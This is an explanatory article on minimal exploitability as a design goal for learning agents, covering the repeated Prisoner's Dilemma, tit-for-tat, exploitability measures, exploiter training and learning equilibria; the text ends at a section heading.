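# Minimal exploitability as a design goal for learning agents

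## What problem is minimal exploitability meant to solve?

Minimal exploitability is a design goal for artificial agents that keep learning while they interact with other agents. An agent comes close to it when no other agent can profit much at its expense, for instance by accepting its cooperation and giving none in return. The goal is easy to meet on its own, because an agent that never cooperates leaves little to exploit. It becomes hard when the agent should also cooperate well with willing partners. Clifton and Riché (2020) called for both in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a working paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between advanced AI systems.

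Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier each use an AI agent to deal with the other. Each firm is a principal, meaning a person or organisation that chooses and deploys an agent to act on its behalf. Each agent is the other's counterpart. Both firms lose if deliveries stop, but each wants every contract to favour it. Neither firm has a say in how the other builds its agent.

Both agents also keep adapting after deployment. A firm facing a counterpart with fixed behaviour could try many approaches and keep the one that works best, but a counterpart that learns will change its behaviour in response to how the firm treats it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit, likens this to training a puppy, where the trainer has to consider both the encounter itself and what the puppy will learn from it. The same unit argues that exploitation matters in practice because most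 people and companies would probably prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. Few would buy a design that cooperates with everybody and gets nothing back, however good its effect on the world would be if everyone used it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

The standard simple model of this conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Clifton and Riché use the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

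| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most against a given choice by the counterpart. Here it is always defection, because defecting earns 0 rather than −1 if the counterpart cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if the counterpart defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, although both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

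An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player gets 0 and the other −3, so Pareto optimality doesn't settle whose interests should take priority. A social dilemma is any game like this one, in which each player has a short-term reason to act selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all of them do.

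When the game is repeated, mutual cooperation can become the best course even for a selfish player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives the usual conditions: the player must care enough about the future, and the game must go on indefinitely or for an unknown number of rounds. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move.

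Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, and each gets −1 per round. Against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat gets −3 in the first round and −2 in every later round. Over 20 rounds that totals −41, one point less than the −40 it would have got by always defecting, because it cooperated in the first round.

A selfish player facing tit-for-tat earns −1 a round by always cooperating, or 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round by always defecting. Let γ be the weight the player puts on a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. Cooperating forever is then worth −1/(1 − γ) in total, and defecting forever is worth −2γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is better whenever γ is above one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 0 and −3 in turn, which is also worse than steady cooperation whenever γ is above one half. A reasonably patient player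 therefore does best by cooperating, and tit-for-tat produces this result without any advance information about the player.

The Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that tit-for-tat proved remarkably robust against human-designed strategies in Robert Axelrod's tournaments. It adds that machine-learning researchers long struggled to produce algorithms that did not end up in mutual defection.

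### Two opposite failures

Most agents in this literature use reinforcement learning. Such an agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. The obvious design, usually called a naive learner, tries to maximise its own principal's reward and treats the counterpart as a fixed part of the environment.

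Two naive learners do badly together. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of them 50 times on the payoffs above, with policies that could react to the previous round. By the end, the agents earned an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Impatience can't explain this, because the agents weighted each round at 0.96 of the one before, far above the one half that cooperation with tit-for-tat requires.

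The likelier explanation is where learning starts. Under random initial policies neither agent's next action depends much on what the other has just done, so defection earns an extra point and provokes almost no retaliation. Both agents drift towards it, and once both defect, neither can improve by cooperating alone. (This is a strong tendency and no law: some simple learners, naive Q-learning among them, can fall into cycles with a good deal of cooperation.)

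*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models, despite the human-like social norms they have from earlier training. It tested several open-source models on three two-player dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma whose actions had the neutral labels A and B so that a model could not simply recall the famous game. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward, drove average rewards down to the level of greedy play in all three dilemmas.

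The opposite failure is to cooperate unconditionally. An agent that always cooperates gets −3 a round against a defector, when it could get −2 by defecting. The defector gets 0. This is worse among learning agents, because it teaches the counterpart to defect. A counterpart that would have done better by cooperating against tit-for-tat here gets 0 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. Piche and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was too cooperative when run with low reasoning effort, and that greedy agents trained by naive reinforcement learning could exploit it.

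### The base game and the learning game

Clifton and Riché distinguish the game between the principals from the base game, which the principals' agents play. The base game has states, actions and rewards, and in general it is a stochastic game. At each step both agents act, and each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and both actions. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, with the last pair of actions as the state.

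The Coin Game, which Clifton and Riché also use, is more complex. A red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. No single move in this game counts as defecting, so it would not make sense to copy the counterpart's last action, as tit-for-tat does.

In the learning game, each principal chooses a learning algorithm for its agent, which is a rule σ that maps everything the agent has observed so far to its current policy. The principals choose σ₁ and σ₂ simultaneously, before the agents start. Each principal i then receives V<sub>i</sub>(σ₁, σ₂), the long-run average reward per step that its agent earns.

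In a small example, the base game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and each principal has three options. All three are formally learning algorithms, although two ignore what they observe. The row principal's payoff comes first.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Always defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
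| Tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The point of payoff that tit-for-tat loses to a defector in the first round doesn't affect the long-run average, which gives no weight to any single round. Two of the nine cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither principal gains by switching alone. In one, both principals deploy permanent defectors, and in the other, both deploy tit-for-tat. The single-round game had only the bad equilibrium, in which both defect.

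Actual learning algorithms produce tables of the same kind. Foerster and colleagues compared a naive learner with their own algorithm, LOLA, which chooses its updates partly for their effect on the other learner's next update. When both sides were naive, each earned −1.99. When one side switched to LOLA, it earned −1.28 and the naive side earned −1.54. When both used LOLA, each earned −1.04. A principal choosing between the two algorithms would therefore pick LOLA whatever the other principal did. This is a fact about the learning game that can't be seen from the base game's payoffs.

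The distinction matters most for algorithms that look cooperative. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies learners that see only their own actions and rewards, yet reach the outcome with the highest total reward when every player uses the same algorithm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of −2. The paper shows how one principal can take advantage of this. With the payoffs above, the argument runs as follows.

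The cheating principal deploys the same algorithm but gives it a false reward, in which defecting against a cooperator counts as 2 instead of 0. The total for that outcome is now 2 − 3 = −1, which is higher than −2, so the two learners settle there. The cheating principal's true reward is 0 a round and the honest principal's is −3. The honest agent cannot detect the cheating, because its observations are the same as they would be in a game where the other player really had those rewards. Shah and Marden use this argument to prove that for every algorithm of this kind, there is some game in which a player gains by deploying a different one.

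That proof doesn't apply to learners with more information. Clifton and Riché assume that both agents observe the state and each other's actions and rewards, so each agent has at least some information to check the other against.

### The two-part goal

In October 2020, Clifton and Riché stated that they aimed to construct learning algorithms that "1) optimize a welfare function in self-play and 2) are minimally exploitable". A welfare function scores a pair of payoffs by their joint value, such as their sum. In self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself or against an agent trained jointly with it.

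The small learning game above shows why both halves are needed. In self-play, always cooperating and tit-for-tat both score −1, so testing against copies can't tell them apart. Against a permanent defector, always defecting and tit-for-tat both score −2. Of the three strategies, only tit-for-tat does well in both cases.

Self-play is an easier test than deployment, where an agent mostly meets agents that somebody else trained. Performance against those agents is cross-play. The Center on Long-Term Risk's March 2021 research overview uses "self-play" for two policies from the same training run and "cross-play" for two from different runs. In Clifton's essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, two teams each train a population of agents until it settles on behaviour that is fair by some reasonable standard. The populations have probably settled on different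 equilibria, so the result can still be a disaster when their agents meet. Clifton concludes that nobody can judge an agent's safety without considering the agents it will face. The self-play half of the goal therefore makes most sense if the principals coordinate beforehand on what their agents will optimise and how.

In January 2020, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* laid out a research agenda on keeping very powerful AI systems out of conflict with one another. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a draft dated 30 June, Clifton and Riché sought a pair of algorithms that maximises the welfare function and that neither principal could gain by abandoning. This is a stricter goal than low exploitability. They proved that such a pair exists under certain assumptions. One is that each agent can verify whether the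 other is following the cooperative algorithm. Another, which they call unrealistic, is ergodicity, meaning roughly that the influence of the game's starting state fades with time.

The phrase "minimally exploitable" appears in the October paper, not in that draft. In the October paper, an agent sees its counterpart's actions and rewards but has to infer the policy behind them, and experiments replace the proof. The paper describes the two-part goal as "in the spirit of" the stricter one. The wording is probably softer because the setting is harder.

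Clifton and Riché defined learning algorithms and their equilibria exactly but gave no formula for "minimally exploitable". Even for tit-for-tat, the degree of exploitability depends on the formula chosen. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat earns −2 a round in the long run, which is one point less than mutual cooperation would bring but as much as any strategy could earn against that counterpart.

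## When does a learning agent count as exploited?

For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss, game theory has a standard answer. Every such game has a value for each player. This is the average payoff the player can guarantee by playing as well as possible, and a perfect counterpart can hold the player to exactly that amount. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, v₁* is player 1's value and v₁(π₁, π₂) is its expected payoff from a pair of strategies, so that

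exploitability of π₁ = v₁* − min v₁(π₁, π₂),

where the minimum runs over everything the counterpart could play.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value is 0. A player that always picks rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player that picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, also does worst against paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. A player that picks all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

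The counterpart's side gives the same number. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value, and because the payoffs sum to zero, that is exactly what the learner loses. (Published figures still need some care. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, add up what each player's best response earns against the other, while Timbers and colleagues halve that sum.)

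A player using its half of a Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability in these games. *Student of Games* (2021) describes this as perfect defence. However, such a player can fail to take advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks each move equally often only breaks even on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock.

### When both sides can gain

In a zero-sum game, the counterpart that harms a learner most also does best for itself. In general-sum games, where the payoffs need not add up to a constant, these are often different counterparts. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a permanent defector harms tit-for-tat most, but a counterpart does best for itself by cooperating, which doesn't hurt tit-for-tat at all.

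Looking only for harm gives strange results. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, consider an adversary that tries to minimise a learner's reward in a cooperative game. One of the adversary's moves gives the learner −1 whatever the learner does, so the adversary always plays it, against its own interest. They call this self-sabotage. The learner can't improve by training against this adversary, because no policy does well against that move.

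The proposed remedy is to admit only adversaries that are rational in a weak sense, meaning that the adversary's policy is a best response to at least one policy the learner might have used. This rules out pointless sabotage in cooperative games and changes nothing in zero-sum games. It helps less in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is a best response to unconditional cooperation. The rule therefore admits permanent defection, and tit-for-tat's worst case remains −2.

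The advice to play one's half of an equilibrium also stops being safe outside two-player zero-sum games. *Student of Games* notes that in two-player zero-sum games, strategies taken from two different equilibria still form an equilibrium together. In the small learning game of the previous section, two tit-for-tat agents form an equilibrium, and so do two permanent defectors. If one principal chooses tit-for-tat and the other chooses a permanent defector, both get −2, and the second principal would have done better with tit-for-tat. Similarly, Piche and colleagues test their language-model agents by experiment because they consider a worst-case guarantee "not straightforward to define in general-sum games".

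### Four candidate measures

The least demanding benchmark is the security value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the counterpart does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here it is −2, since defecting never earns less than that. If some counterpart can push a learner below this level, the learner would have been safer ignoring the counterpart and playing the strategy that guarantees the security value. Loss below the security value is the measure closest to exploitability in zero-sum games.

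Measuring loss below the security value misses a common form of exploitation, though. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 0.5 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. Swerving guarantees 0.25, which is the security value. Suppose the other driver is a bully, which commits to an unfair demand and relies on the learner to give in. The bully drives straight every time, so a learner that always finds its best response will swerve every time. It earns 0.25 and the bully earns 1, yet the learner's loss below the security value is zero.

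A fair payoff is a higher benchmark. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution, which is the pair of average payoffs, among those the two players could reach together, that maximises the smaller of their gains over their security values. In Chicken, the players reach it by taking turns to swerve. Each then averages 0.625, so the learner facing the bully is 0.375 short. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player the fair payoff of −1.

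This measure must restrict which counterparts count, because otherwise no learner could avoid a loss. A permanent defector can hold any learner to −2, one point below the fair payoff, though it lowers its own payoff by doing so. The measure should count only the learner's payoff against a counterpart that maximizes its own payoff. (DiGiovanni and Tewari's formal condition has a similar restriction, that a bully must not be able to earn more than its own fair share.) Both this measure and loss below the security value are kinds of exploitation loss, which is how far a learner's payoff falls below a stated benchmark when its counterpart exploits it.

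Deviation gain looks at the other principal's incentives instead. It is the most a counterpart can gain by replacing the cooperative algorithm with another one. If both principals were going to deploy the same algorithm σ in a symmetric game, the deviation gain is

G(σ) = sup V₂(σ, σ′) − V₂(σ, σ),

where V₂ is the second principal's long-run average payoff and the supremum, or least upper bound, runs over every algorithm σ′ that it could deploy instead. This formula follows from Clifton and Riché's definition of a learning equilibrium. When G(σ) is zero, neither principal has a reason to switch, so the pair is a learning equilibrium. (In an asymmetric game, the counterpart's half of the cooperative pair takes the place of the second σ.) Online-learning theory has a neighbouring notion, non-manipulability, which concerns whether a counterpart that knows the algorithm can gain by varying its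 play over time.

The last candidate is whether the counterpart can outscore the learner. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) examines whether a player who knows that the opponent uses tit-for-tat can use that knowledge to earn more than the opponent. This matters in a tournament, or in an evolutionary model where strategies spread by doing better than their rivals, but it matters less to most principals. A manufacturer that makes 5 million from a contract is no worse off because its supplier made 8 million. The comparison also needs both players' payoffs on a common scale, which is natural for money but doubtful for many other goals.

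### The four measures on three strategies

The table shows these measures for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using long-run average payoffs. The loss below the fair payoff is calculated against a best-responding counterpart. For both the loss below the security value and the counterpart's lead, the table gives the largest value that any counterpart can cause.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
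| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss below the security value (−2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss below the fair payoff (−1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deviation gain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterpart's largest lead | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff in self-play | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Always-cooperate fails on every measure, since a counterpart that switches to defection gains 1 a round and leaves the learner at −3.

Always-defect has a deviation gain of zero, because a counterpart can't get more than −2 against it. It never falls below the security value, and no counterpart outscores it. Its only shortfall is one point relative to the fair payoff, and calling this exploitation would be odd, since the counterpart also gets only −2. A learner can fall short of the fair payoff either because others take advantage of it or because it refuses to cooperate, and the self-play row is what distinguishes the two cases.

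Tit-for-tat has zeros throughout. After a counterpart defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, the counterpart must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects before it can exploit tit-for-tat's cooperation again. The two rounds cancel out, so both players earn the same average over the long run. That average is highest when the counterpart always cooperates.

Murase and Baek (2020) name two of these properties in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. A "partner" cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and if a counterpart's defection leaves the partner with less than the mutual-cooperation payoff, the counterpart also gets less than that payoff. A "rival" never earns less than its counterpart. Always-defect is a rival but not a partner, always-cooperate is neither, and tit-for-tat is both as long as nobody makes mistakes. Ueda (2025) notes in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* that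 the same is true of grim trigger, which cooperates until the counterpart defects and then defects forever.

Deviation gain fits Clifton and Riché's goal best of the four measures, because they wanted algorithms in the spirit of a learning equilibrium. But it doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from always-defect, and it measures how much the counterpart gains by deviating, not how much the learner loses. In the always-cooperate column, the counterpart gains 1 and the learner loses 2, relative to mutual cooperation. A useful evaluation would therefore report the deviation gain, the exploitation loss and the self-play payoff together.

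### Tit-for-tat over T rounds

In a game of finite length, individual rounds matter. Each defection gives the defector one extra point and lowers the other player's score by two. Against tit-for-tat, a defector therefore gains one point now and loses two in the next round, unless the defection comes in the last round.

A counterpart that knows its game against tit-for-tat will last T rounds should cooperate until the last round and then defect. It earns −T + 1 in total instead of −T, so it gains 1/T a round by deviating. Tit-for-tat earns −T − 2, which is 2/T a round below the fair payoff. A permanent defector earns less for itself but leaves tit-for-tat 1/T a round below the security value and 3/T a round behind the defector. In a 20-round game, these four per-round figures are 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15.

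All four are positive for every finite T and shrink towards zero as T grows. Duersch and colleagues prove more generally that in every symmetric game with two actions per player, the counterpart's total lead over tit-for-tat never exceeds the largest payoff difference possible in one round, however long the game lasts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that difference is 3.

### Why "minimal" and not "zero"

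An agent that starts by cooperating with an unknown counterpart risks losing something before it can react. Tit-for-tat reacts after one round, but a learning agent in a complicated game may need thousands of its limited steps to work out what its counterpart is doing.

Noise adds a second difficulty. Suppose each player occasionally makes the opposite of its intended move. When two tit-for-tat agents meet, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If accidents are rare and equally likely for both players, the agents spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, and their payoff averages −1.5. A counterpart that always cooperates avoids these cycles of retaliation and averages close to −1. Tit-for-tat now has a deviation gain of 0.5,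 but the learner also gains half a point when the counterpart switches, so a positive deviation gain doesn't prove exploitation either.

Murase and Baek point out that a player must forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, without knowing the other player's intention. They searched by computer for deterministic strategies that are both partners and rivals when errors are rare. Noise makes such strategies rare in this small game but doesn't rule them out. No strategy that remembers only the last round qualifies. Eight of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds do, as do about 7 trillion of those that remember three, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

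Learning agents have less information, since the counterpart's policy, which they must infer, is changing and partly random. Clifton and Riché's algorithm runs a statistical test on the counterpart's actions and punishes the counterpart when the test indicates defection. They also built an exploiter that simulates the test and behaves selfishly only when it predicts it will pass.

Over 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, when both sides used the cooperative algorithm with its least suspicious setting, each averaged −1.11. When one side switched to the exploiter designed for that setting, the exploiter averaged −0.98 and the learner −1.41. The deviation gain was about 0.13 and the learner's loss about 0.30. With standard errors of up to 0.1, the loss is clearer than the gain. The two sides were cooperating by the end of the runs, so the gain and the loss would both shrink over a longer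 horizon.

No algorithm does well against every counterpart. DiGiovanni and Tewari cite a result that, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no algorithm can guarantee a best response to a counterpart that may be either grim trigger or always-cooperate. The two behave identically until the learner defects. If the learner never defects, it gets −1 a round against always-cooperate when it could have had 0. If it defects even once, grim trigger defects forever after, and the learner gets at most −2 a round when it could have had −1. A deterministic learner therefore falls one point a round short against one of them.

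A claim of low exploitability has to specify which counterparts it covers, because allowing more algorithms σ′ can raise the deviation gain but never lower it. The claim also has to specify the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, tit-for-tat copies its counterpart's previous move, so a counterpart that knows this can play whatever beats its own previous move and win every round after the first.

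### Freezing an agent and training against it

Computing a best response exactly is feasible only in small games. *NashPG* (2025) does so for two miniature versions of poker by working through every situation a player can face. For larger games, researchers usually freeze the policy of the agent under test. Its opponent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with some randomness, and any standard reinforcement-learning method can search for a good response. The agent trained this way is called the exploiter. *NashPG* trains a new exploiter against each saved version of the agent, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one until it stops improving.

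The result is only a lower bound, because a better exploiter might earn more. Timbers and colleagues checked how much such a search can miss, using a form of two-player poker with restricted betting and some very simple players whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that bets at random, their trained exploiter won 8.71 of the possible 8.80 big blinds per game (a big blind is a standard forced bet). Against a player that always calls, it won only 1.61 of a possible 2.33. A simpler search built on poker knowledge won less against the random player (5.69) but nearly the maximum against the caller (2.31).

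Recent work tries to measure exploitability more accurately. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods and reports the highest score. The two weaker exploiters reached at least 94% of the best one's score in every setting, which is reassuring unless all three miss the same weaknesses. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) tests an agent for competitive Pokémon battles by giving its opponent the agent's exact move probabilities at every decision. The opponent then chooses the best reply under a fixed evaluation of the position. With payoffs from −1 to 1, the opponent gained 0.0004 on average when the agent randomised as intended, and 0.117 when the agent always chose its most likely move. The measurement leaves out moves and situations that the agent's simplified model ignores.

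A falling score can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the exploiters' winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, so good exploits may have remained and become harder to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an exploiter needs is itself informative. A strong chess program with one fatal weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, but the first is much harder to beat.

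Testing an agent against a fixed list of hostile counterparts takes less compute but is a weaker test. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) estimates exploitability as an average over a pool of opponents that includes a permanent defector and an aggressive bidder. An agent can pass this kind of test and still be open to an exploit outside the pool. *Learning to Contest* (2026) gives some idea of how much the type of opponent matters in training. It trained cooperative agents in groups of six and then trained free-riders to take advantage of them. Agents that had learned alongside an adapting exploiter scored about 1.2 to 1.5 on its free-riding ratio, where higher is worse, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for agents that had faced only a static adversary.

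In general-sum games, the lower bound applies to what the exploiter earns, and so to the deviation gain, but not to the learner's loss against a true best response. For example, an exploiter that never learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat keeps defecting and leaves tit-for-tat at −2, whereas a true best response would leave it at −1. The test should therefore record both players' payoffs, as Piche and colleagues do with language models.

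For an agent that keeps learning, it also matters what the tester freezes, because freezing the policy can hide a weakness in how the agent learns. For example, the tester might freeze the learner that always finds its best response in Chicken at a moment when it is driving straight. The exploiter's best reply is then to swerve for 0.25, so the agent looks safe. But if the agent keeps learning, an exploiter that drives straight for long enough will teach it to swerve, and the exploiter will then collect 1 a round.

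The alternative is to freeze the learning algorithm and let the policy change. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by using a fixed neural network as the learning rule. The agent starts from a random policy and updates it after every match. The exploiter trains to maximise its total payoff over the learner's lifetime, so it can accept early losses to steer the learner towards policies that are more profitable for the exploiter. It can also see the learner's current policy before choosing its own, which makes the test harsher than most deployments would be.

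An agent can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) froze the weights of agents that adapt to what they have seen so far in an episode, much as a language model adapts to a conversation. New agents trained against them learned to extort them, exploiting that adaptation to take a larger share of the reward.

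## Why pair low exploitability with high welfare in self-play?

Neither low exploitability nor high welfare in self-play is enough by itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no principal can gain by deviating when everyone deploys permanent defectors, but these agents do badly against each other. Unconditional cooperators do well together, but a principal can gain by deploying a defector against them. If principals were advised to deploy unconditional cooperators, any who expected the others to follow the advice would have a reason not to. An algorithm with both properties does well in self-play without creating this problem.

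### How the two halves make an equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, argued that designers of artificial agents have no reason to expect one another to use the same algorithm. They therefore analysed the learning game itself. A pair of learning algorithms (σ₁, σ₂) is a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂)

for every alternative σ₁′ and σ₂′. Brafman and Tennenholtz require the inequalities to hold in every game that the agents might turn out to be playing, since neither agent knows the payoffs at the start. Clifton and Riché state them for one given learning game, and call a learning equilibrium welfare-optimal if it also maximises a welfare function.

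Suppose the game is symmetric, both principals deploy σ, no pair of algorithms scores higher on the welfare function than (σ, σ), and the deviation gain G(σ) is zero. Zero deviation gain means that V₂(σ, σ′) ≤ V₂(σ, σ) for every σ′, which is the second inequality. By symmetry, the first principal would earn the same from a switch as the second, so the first inequality also holds. The pair (σ, σ) is therefore a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium.

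If G(σ) is instead a small number ε, neither principal can gain more than ε by switching, and the pair is an ε-equilibrium. That may be good enough in practice, since a principal won't bother to design an exploiter if the effort outweighs the gain. In an asymmetric game, the two principals can have different deviation gains, and ε is the larger one.

A bound on exploitation loss doesn't give the same result. Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, defects only after two defections in a row, so two copies always cooperate. No counterpart can push tit-for-two-tats's long-run average below the security value of −2, because a counterpart that defects more than half the time must often defect twice in a row, and tit-for-two-tats then defects in return. Its loss below the security value is therefore zero. But a counterpart that defects every second round never triggers retaliation.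 It averages −0.5, half a point more than it would get by cooperating, while tit-for-two-tats averages −2. Two copies of tit-for-two-tats are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could gain by switching to this strategy.

If a pair of algorithms maximises the sum of the two payoffs, a deviation can't raise the total, so the learner loses at least as much as the deviating counterpart gains. A cap on the learner's loss relative to its *self-play* payoff therefore also caps the counterpart's gain from deviating. This argument already relies on the welfare half of the goal, and it works only when welfare is the sum of the payoffs.

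### Why convergence to a Nash equilibrium is too weak

Much of the earlier work aimed instead for learners to settle on a Nash equilibrium of the game they are playing. Clifton and Riché object that this doesn't stop a principal from gaining by deploying a different algorithm.

Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, shows why. Suppose both principals deploy learners that always find their best response, and the learners happen to settle on the first driving straight and the second swerving. Neither learner can gain by changing its action alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the single round. But the choice of algorithms is not an equilibrium, because the second principal gets 0.25 and would have got 1 by deploying a bully.

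Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two formal criteria for learning agents. "Rationality" requires a learner to find the best response to any counterpart that settles on a fixed policy. "Convergence" requires the learner itself to settle on a fixed policy, though in practice researchers required this only in self-play. *AWESOME*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, gave the first algorithm proven to find best responses to fixed policies and reach a Nash equilibrium in self-play in every finite repeated game. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium".

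AWESOME starts by playing its part of a precomputed equilibrium of the single round. After each stretch of play, it compares how often every player chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If these don't match, it provisionally assumes that the others are playing some other fixed policy and looks for a best response. If their behaviour keeps shifting, it discards what it has learned and starts again. The stretches grow longer and the tests stricter over time, so chance fluctuations eventually stop causing restarts.

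In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two AWESOME agents defect from the start, find that each other's action frequencies match the equilibrium, and go on defecting forever. Conitzer and Sandholm chose single-round equilibria because these always exist and don't depend on how players weigh the future. They acknowledge that repeated games have other equilibria, in which players condition their behaviour on what the other player did, as in tit-for-tat.

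Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, made the same complaint about convergence and proposed three criteria about payoffs instead:

- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of counterparts, the learner earns nearly as much as a best response would.
- **Compatibility:** in self-play, it earns nearly as much as it would in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for both players.
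- **Safety:** against anyone at all, it earns nearly its security value.

The learner must meet all three with high probability and within a reasonable number of rounds. *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* describes compatibility as stricter than convergence because it also sets a standard for the payoff. That standard can still be low, since mutual defection meets it in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the equilibria are those of the single-round game.

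None of the three criteria limits what a counterpart can gain by deviating, and in Powers and Shoham's tests, a counterpart could gain by doing so. Their algorithm, built for counterparts with fixed policies, begins by trying to bully. It then keeps bullying, switches to a best response, or retreats to the safe strategy, depending on how the counterpart reacts. In a tournament over many families of games, it earned more than the other algorithms against every counterpart except itself. A pure bully earned more against the algorithm than a second copy did, because the algorithm always yields to that bully in games like Chicken. A principal who expected to meet this algorithm would therefore have done better, averaged over those games, by deploying the bully than by deploying a second copy. However, the bully finished near the bottom in self-play.

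Formal guarantees of this sort are also a poor guide to how much an algorithm earns against a mixed field. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, ran a much larger comparison and found that ordinary Q-learning, a naive learner, outperformed many algorithms that were more complicated. But a test against a fixed pool doesn't limit how much a counterpart designed to exploit Q-learning could gain.

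Brafman and Tennenholtz instead required the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium. Their "efficient" learning equilibrium also requires that, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, deviations stop benefiting the player who deviates and both players receive about the payoff that some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game would give them.

They also showed how to build one when each player sees the other's actions and payoffs. If each player has k actions, the two first play all k² combinations in a fixed order, which reveals the whole payoff table. They then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it. If one player deviates, the other punishes, even if it has seen only part of the table. The punisher assumes that every untried combination gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and plays the strategy that would most limit the deviator's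 payoff if that were true. In each stretch of play, either the punishment works about as well as expected or an untried combination comes up and the punisher learns its true payoffs. There are only k² combinations to learn, so the deviator can't use untried ones to escape punishment for long.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this construction too ends in mutual defection. Neither player gains by deviating, but welfare is low. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore offered a second version that maximises the players' total payoff, with side payments so that neither player ends up below its security value.

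### Four welfare functions

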